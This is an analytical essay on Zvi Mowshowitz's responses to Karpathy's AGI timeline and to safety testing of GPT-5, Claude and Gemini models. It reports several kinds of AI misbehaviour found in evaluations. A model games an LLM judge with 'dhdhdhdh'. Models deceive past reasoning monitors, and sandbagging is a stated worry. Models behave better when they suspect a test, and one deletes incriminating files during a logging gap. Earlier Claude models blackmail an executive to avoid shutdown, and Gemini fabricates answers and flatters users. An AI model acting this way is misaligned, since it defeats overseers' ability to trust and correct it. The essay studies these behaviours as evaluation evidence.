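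Some readers replied that the disappointment was justified. One argued that two years of releases had fallen short of the companies' promises and that there was no agreed measure of progress towards AGI. This reader wrote that building a bigger trebuchet doesn't bring anyone closer to orbit. Another thought models were improving mainly at things they already did well, and still could not learn from one session to the next. A third disagreed, and said Claude Opus 4 had set up a complete system for hosting websites in an hour or two.

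The complaint about hype is fair, and Mowshowitz shares it, but a company can overpromise while its models improve steadily. His answer to the trebuchet comparison is weaker. METR's chart shows that models are finishing longer software tasks, but it can't show whether the same methods will lead to AGI.

### Karpathy's case for a decade

Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about ten years away. He wanted an agent that could work like an employee or an intern, and said that current ones lacked the intelligence, memory and computer skills. According to Patel's transcript, *Andrej Karpathy*, he based the estimate on 15 years of watching other people's predictions fail.

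Mowshowitz thought a decade was "an eternity" to wait for useful agents, though less strange as a forecast for full AGI. He suggested that 2026 might be the real year of the agent, with larger effects in 2027 and 2028. He and Karpathy disagreed most about whether progress would speed up. Karpathy expected data, chips and algorithms each to keep improving modestly, much as they had before. Mowshowitz replied that the next ten years could not resemble the last ten, because investment was now enormous and AI was already accelerating AI research.

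Karpathy had good evidence on this point from recently writing nanochat, a small working imitation of ChatGPT. He found coding agents of little help because they kept reverting to standard solutions he had deliberately avoided. He added that models are weak at code nobody has written before, which is what AI researchers are trying to write. He gave this as a reason for his longer timelines, and Mowshowitz accepted it as relevant evidence.

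Karpathy also called reinforcement learning "terrible", but said everything before it was worse. A model might attempt a maths problem hundreds of times, and the training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Developers would prefer to grade each step, but if they use another language model as the judge, the model in training learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. Karpathy described a case in which scores suddenly became perfect because the model was writing "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct.

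Mowshowitz compared reinforcement learning to democracy and said that a better method seemed "super doable", but he admitted that researchers had presumably tried his next ten ideas without success. That leaves little reason for his optimism. Later results fit Karpathy's diagnosis fairly well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes large gains from reinforcement learning in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

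Karpathy guessed that a "cognitive core" with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could eventually think well and look up whatever facts it lacked. Current leading models have about a trillion. Mowshowitz objected that knowledge is part of thinking and compared such a model to a clever young person with no experience, but neither man had an experiment to settle the question. One of Mowshowitz's readers defended the idea better than Karpathy had, arguing that a model that has memorised an answer can earn its reward without reasoning, so memorisation gets in the way of learning to reason.

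### From a share of work to a rate of growth

Karpathy's most surprising claim was that AGI would leave economic growth near 2 percent a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in gross domestic product (GDP) figures and could not find it, because each spread slowly and kept the old trend going. Patel objected that AGI would be labour itself, like adding billions of skilled people, and that growth had risen about tenfold in the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz agreed with Patel and could not see how Karpathy could expect both an intelligence explosion and no change in growth.

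Karpathy had guessed that people could do 10 to 20 percent of work from home. In reply, Mowshowitz tried to work out how much of the economy was at stake.

1. About 30 to 35 percent of work is purely knowledge work and 12 to 17 percent purely manual. Splitting the mixed remainder in half makes knowledge work about 60 percent of all tasks.
2. If an hour of knowledge work is worth twice an hour of other work, its share of value is (0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1), or 75 percent.
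3. Karpathy had imagined AI doing 80 percent of the volume in a job and people the rest. Mowshowitz assumed that the human part was worth more and credited AI with 60 percent of the value.
4. AI would then provide 0.75 × 0.6, or 45 percent, of all economic value.

With Karpathy's share, the result would be only 6 to 12 percent. But the two men were counting different things, because Mowshowitz included the knowledge part of jobs that nobody can do from home. Only his first input has published support, a McKinsey estimate that 31 percent of American workers did knowledge work in 2010. That estimate counts workers rather than the value of their work. The even split, the double value and the 60 percent are assumptions. If knowledge work were worth no more per hour than other work, the result would fall to 36 percent.

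Even if the 45 percent figure is correct, it is a share of work, not a growth rate. If AI did that share at no cost and everyone it replaced moved to the remaining 55 percent, output could see a one-time rise of about 82 percent (1 ÷ 0.55). Spread over ten years, that would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth; over thirty years, about 2. If the displaced workers found nothing useful to do, the automation might add very little.

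Bottlenecks can also limit the gain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Mowshowitz's calculation shows that Karpathy may have underestimated how much work AI could affect. To refute the 2 percent forecast, Mowshowitz also needed an argument about speed, and Patel's point about billions of new workers and inventors comes closer to one.

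### Slow does not mean safe

Mowshowitz granted that AGI might take ten years and arrive without a sudden jump. He objected to people concluding from this that life will stay normal and that nobody need worry about extinction or loss of control. He argued that a gradual transition "ends up in the same place", but gives people more time, which they may or may not use well.

Karpathy told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of control and understanding, as people put automated systems everywhere and fewer people understood the result. He imagined many competing AIs, some of which go rogue while others fight them off. Individuals might still direct their own systems even as society lost the ability to get the outcomes it wanted.

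Mowshowitz agreed with almost all of this picture. He thought it was what would happen by default if people first solved several problems that looked impossible to him. He was puzzled that Karpathy could describe it so calmly and offer no way to prevent it. Karpathy said afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at San Francisco house parties but still optimistic compared with those of AI sceptics. Many listeners took away only that AGI was far off. Mowshowitz was right that this misread the interview, because a forecast of AGI by 2035 followed by a loss of control is not reassuring.

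### How the forecasts look in late 2026

METR's time-horizon estimates kept rising. In November 2025 it put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, which it again called on trend. By May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about seven times GPT-5's. It has since added much longer tasks, and the title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) includes the words *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

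The clearest sign of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This supports Mowshowitz against Karpathy on whether progress would speed up, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, less than a year away. METR (2026) was more cautious and considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model it had tested, could fully automate AI research.

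Agents also improved faster than "a decade" suggests. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the month of the Karpathy interview, when the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

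In the interview, Karpathy had called autocomplete his "sweet spot" for programming, but his habits changed within weeks. In January 2026 he wrote on X that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand or with autocomplete to leaving about 80 percent to agents. He also complained that the agents made unchecked assumptions and overcomplicated things.

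Models still do not meet his standard of an AI employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none did the work as well as Epoch expects of its staff. Experts still disagree about how long that will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent.

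Karpathy's growth forecast has had no real test, because he was predicting growth after AGI, and by his definition AGI has not arrived. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the government had revised its growth figure upwards, partly because of investment in AI. But spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is a better guide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it 2.1 percent above the previous year in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), at the low end of its range over the past two years. That looks like the 2 percent growth Karpathy forecast for after AGI.

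## How did he judge whether GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were safe?

Mowshowitz often thought the developers' tests proved less than they seemed to, but he did not argue that any of the four models was likely to cause a catastrophe. He took most of his evidence on dangerous abilities and deception from the system cards, and much of his evidence on everyday honesty from users. He ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first and had his most serious complaints about Gemini 3 Pro.

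### GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated monitor that checked GPT-5-Thinking's written reasoning for deception in a large sample of conversations typical of real use. The monitor flagged 2.1 percent of GPT-5's responses and 4.8 percent of o3's. When researchers tested it on an internal set of honest and deceptive conversations, 81 percent of its flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive conversations (its recall).

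Mowshowitz put little trust in a rate as low as 2.1 percent from a monitor with 81 percent precision. Suppose the internal set had 1,000 conversations, half of them deceptive. The monitor would catch 420 of the 500 deceptive ones. For 81 percent of its flags to be correct, it would also have to flag about 99 of the honest ones, or 20 percent. But a monitor that flags 20 percent of honest responses can't flag only 2.1 percent of all responses in real use. So either the internal set had far fewer deceptive cases, or its honest cases were unusually hard to classify. Precision depends on the mix of cases, so the 81 percent may not apply to real conversations.

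He is right to distrust the exact figure, but he has less reason to distrust the comparison with o3. If the precision and recall held in real use, the true rates would be about 2.0 percent for GPT-5 and 4.6 percent for o3. The two models would be equally deceptive if the monitor caught only about 37 percent of GPT-5's deceptions but still caught 84 percent of o3's. That could happen if GPT-5 had learned to keep deception out of its written reasoning. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to do so.

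Mowshowitz had a better objection to how GPT-5 was trained. OpenAI had given it impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting it could not do them. He asked whether this was training on the test, and whether the model would stay honest in situations nobody had thought to include. OpenAI's own results suggest the honesty carried over only partly. One test, which closely resembled a situation used in training, removed the images from questions about images. Deceptive answers there fell from 87 percent for o3 to 9 percent for GPT-5. In typical conversations the rate fell by a little more than half. On AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 recognised 53 percent of the cases where it should not answer, compared with 44 percent for o3.

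Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, put GPT-5 in more than 180 situations designed to tempt it into deception. It acted deceptively in about 4 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for o3 and 28 percent for a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful. Mowshowitz inferred that developers must create a helpful-only model before they can get an honest one, and that this stage of training might be the one to worry about. The 28 percent rate is a good reason to guard such models closely, but OpenAI says it custom-trained the helpful-only version for its tests, so these results don't show that every model goes through such a stage.

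He was also struck by a run in which GPT-5 identified METR and the exact METR task it was working on in its reasoning. He thought this made sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, almost inevitable once a model is skilled enough and would benefit from it. METR's monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs, and METR judged that GPT-5 was far short of the abilities it would need to cause a disaster on its own.

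Mowshowitz was fairly reassured about misuse. Nineteen testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They reported 46, and OpenAI judged that three had produced information practically useful for a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute found one that beat every layer of protection, and OpenAI was patching it. Mowshowitz pointed out that such layers work only if failed attempts lead to bans and attackers cannot easily open new accounts.

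Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to run its tests for catastrophic risk on GPT-5-Pro, the strongest version, although it did run the biological tests on Pro. He also regretted that OpenAI had not retrained GPT-5 to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, as it had with its weaker open-weight model. The online system card now lists more than 5,000 hours of outside testing, not the 9,000 he quoted, so his average per tester would fall to 12.5 hours.

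### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 largely with an automated auditor, a Claude model that plays the user, invents the setting and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored less than half as high for misaligned behaviour as Claude Sonnet 4, its best predecessor. But in about 13 percent of the auditor's transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. In one, a simulated user kept stating political opinions and dropping them at the first objection, and Claude replied, "I think you're testing me".

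Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* compares relying on the model to mention its suspicions with expecting a cheat to confess to the exam supervisor. Apollo found no strategic deception by an early version, compared with rates of up to 12 percent for other models, but could not rule out that awareness of the tests was part of the reason.

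In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Mowshowitz thought the model's awareness of being tested was not the main cause of its better results. Sonnet 4.5 had improved even on tests with so little context that they could have been real requests. Anthropic's staff had used early versions for ordinary work, where the model has the least reason to suspect a test, and saw fewer problems than with earlier models. He also put weight on a result from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 16.6 percent of cases, against 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. When the institute asked it to sort tests from real use, though, it did no better than earlier models. That suggests it had become more willing to say it suspected a test without getting better at recognising one. Mowshowitz counted this in its favour, since he thought a model that noticed a test and adjusted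 its behaviour without saying so would be the misaligned one.

Mowshowitz also tried to estimate how much test awareness reduced misbehaviour. When Anthropic filtered out the auditor's most implausible messages, test awareness fell by about 25 percent and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5 percent. From this he extrapolated an effect of about 20 percent, though he was unsure whether the figures were relative or absolute. Anthropic treats the 25 percent as a relative change in the awareness score. On that reading, removing all awareness would raise Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour by a fifth and leave it well below Sonnet 4's. But the filter removed only the clumsiest clues, and the score counts only suspicions the model expressed, so removing the rest could have a larger effect.

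Anthropic directly tested whether unspoken awareness of being tested affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Inside a model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a very large space of numbers. Researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to tests, fiction or fakery, and suppressed them one at a time while the model worked through 100 invented situations in which it could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. Without this suppression, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. With some of the directions suppressed, it misbehaved in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases. In one scenario it deleted incriminating files during a gap in the fictional company's logging. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour.

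Anthropic stressed that even the worst result was below Sonnet 4's rate of about 11 percent. With 100 prompts, a gap of two or three points means little, so awareness could account for most of the improvement on this test. Two other tests are more reassuring. When the model was invited to sabotage research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with more than 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In situations about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

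Mowshowitz accepted that Sonnet 4.5 was probably better aligned than Sonnet 4, but he was less confident than Anthropic that the problem of test awareness was contained. His best argument was that a model that is sure nobody is testing it might behave much worse than one whose suspicions have been suppressed. He was less convincing about an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when its suspicions were suppressed even though it mentioned tests less. He inferred that the earlier version had been more aware of being tested but had not said so. But Anthropic found that the internal signs of awareness grew stronger during training, which suggests that the earlier version was less aware.

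He also wrongly dismissed the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 did well on a blackmail test because it had read about the scenario. Earlier Claude models had often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, while Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 trials of this and similar scenarios. Mowshowitz thought the model's training data was too old to include the scenario, but the data included web pages up to July 2025, and Anthropic had described the scenario in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Still, such prior exposure can't easily explain the equally good results on two newer sets of scenarios.

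The day after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, he gave a provisional verdict on it as a product. He found Anthropic's claim that it was the best model for coding and computer use credible, and made it his default for questions that did not need GPT-5-Pro.

### Gemini 3 Pro

The phrase "a vast intelligence with no spine" comes from Gemini itself, in a conversation about consciousness in which it agreed with everything the user suggested. Mowshowitz did not treat the remark as proof, because he knew that a model with no spine would also agree to this description. He used the phrase to mean that Gemini gives the answer it predicts people want, sometimes to a question they did not ask, and makes one up if it has none.

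The clearest measurement comes from a test by Artificial Analysis, which compares models. Gemini was the most accurate, answering 53 percent of difficult factual questions correctly, up from a previous best of 39 percent. But when it could not answer correctly, it made up an answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.1 and 48 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

The rest of his case comes mainly from users' reports. One user asked Gemini to transcribe an audio file and got an invented conversation, after which Gemini admitted that it could not read audio. Karpathy found that an early version denied it was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that when Gemini edited her reporting, its reasoning treated the material as fiction. She suspected that Google had trained it so heavily on tests that it treated other situations as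 tests too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, which is a simpler explanation for the model's confusion about the date in November, but doesn't explain why it rejected the evidence people showed it.

In *Gemini 3*, Mowshowitz did not believe the model posed a frontier safety problem, but he called it seriously misaligned because it pursued its training objectives at the expense of the conversation. He found Google's safety report very frustrating because Google withheld important information or made it hard to find.

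The documents support his assessment. The model card gives safety scores only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, Google reports a change of 10.4 percentage points in text safety, but not the rate for either model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives more detail. It defines a critical level of ability for each kind of danger and concludes that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of them. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro crossed Google's early-warning threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the previous models. It solved none of 13 new challenges that simulate a complete attack, so Google judged it still below the critical level.

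Google does not name any of its outside safety testers. They found that Gemini had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances, but Google does not say how often this happened or what the circumstances were. Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because Gemini was bad at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation. It had passed one of four tests of stealth and three of 11 tests of situational awareness. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophe, but it does not address lesser harms, such as an agent lying to a customer about its work. One of Mowshowitz's readers gave Google credit for publishing safety results at launch, since those for Gemini 2.5 had come a month late.

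Others disagreed that Gemini lacked a spine. Labenz found it "not afraid to tell you when you're wrong", and Anca Dragan, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, praised it for the same quality. A reader pointed to a benchmark of flattery and encouragement of delusions, on which Gemini 3 scored in the middle but better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later outside test by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, tested whether models would write persuasive text on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request without a jailbreak. Helping a malicious user is a different fault from inventing an answer, but both fit a model that is too ready to give people what they ask for.

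Even so, Mowshowitz made Gemini his default for the few days before Opus 4.5 came out. He preferred talking to Claude and used Sonnet when he knew it could do the job. He warned that a more intelligent Gemini 4 or 5 with the same character could be very dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4.5

In *AI #144* Mowshowitz called Opus 4.5 "probably the best model", and by the following Monday he had dropped the "probably". He considered it the most capable and most aligned model available, and wrote that no model since GPT-4 had received such universal praise. Much of his evidence was this praise, from people who had used Opus for a week at most. He acknowledged that it was expensive and that other models were better at some specialised jobs.

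Outside tests supported him more on safety than on intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Opus second on average, behind Gemini 3 Pro, for both text and images. Opus led by only 0.2 points on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On the centre's index of risky behaviour, Opus was the safest frontier model and Gemini came ninth. But according to the newsletter, Anthropic's own audit found some weakness to jailbreaks, some dishonesty and a tendency to recognise tests.

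Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.5 had reached either of two thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. The first was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Low enough benchmark scores would have ruled this out, but Opus had roughly reached the cutoff, so the company also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily. None thought it could fully replace such a researcher. The second threshold was substantial help to a state's weapons programme. In a trial, experts planned better with Opus than with earlier models, but their plans still had errors that would have caused failure. Anthropic admitted that ruling out these thresholds was becoming harder.

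Mowshowitz agreed that Opus was the best-aligned model for practical purposes, but complained that Anthropic, like Google, had run some tests without publishing the results. He also thought that alignment of this quality would not be enough to survive superintelligence. The survey of eighteen employees deserves more suspicion than either point. They know the model well, but they have a stake in its release, and their opinions replaced a measurement just when it stopped giving reassuring results.

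### Trusting the tests since then

In April 2026, OpenAI added new monitoring results to the GPT-5 card. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning detected far more than monitors that saw only its actions. GPT-5's reasoning was easier to monitor than o3's, and the model could do little to change its reasoning on request. This makes it less likely that GPT-5's measured deception rate was only 2.1 percent because the model hid its deceptions.

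These results cover only GPT-5 and o3, and they don't resolve Mowshowitz's concern about Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic learned that Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested largely from its written output, and a later model might recognise a test without a trace in its reasoning. Researchers would then have to look for signs of this inside the model. That method was still rough in 2025. Anthropic's researchers set the strength of the suppression ad hoc, and wrote that more systematic methods would be important for confidence in such experiments.
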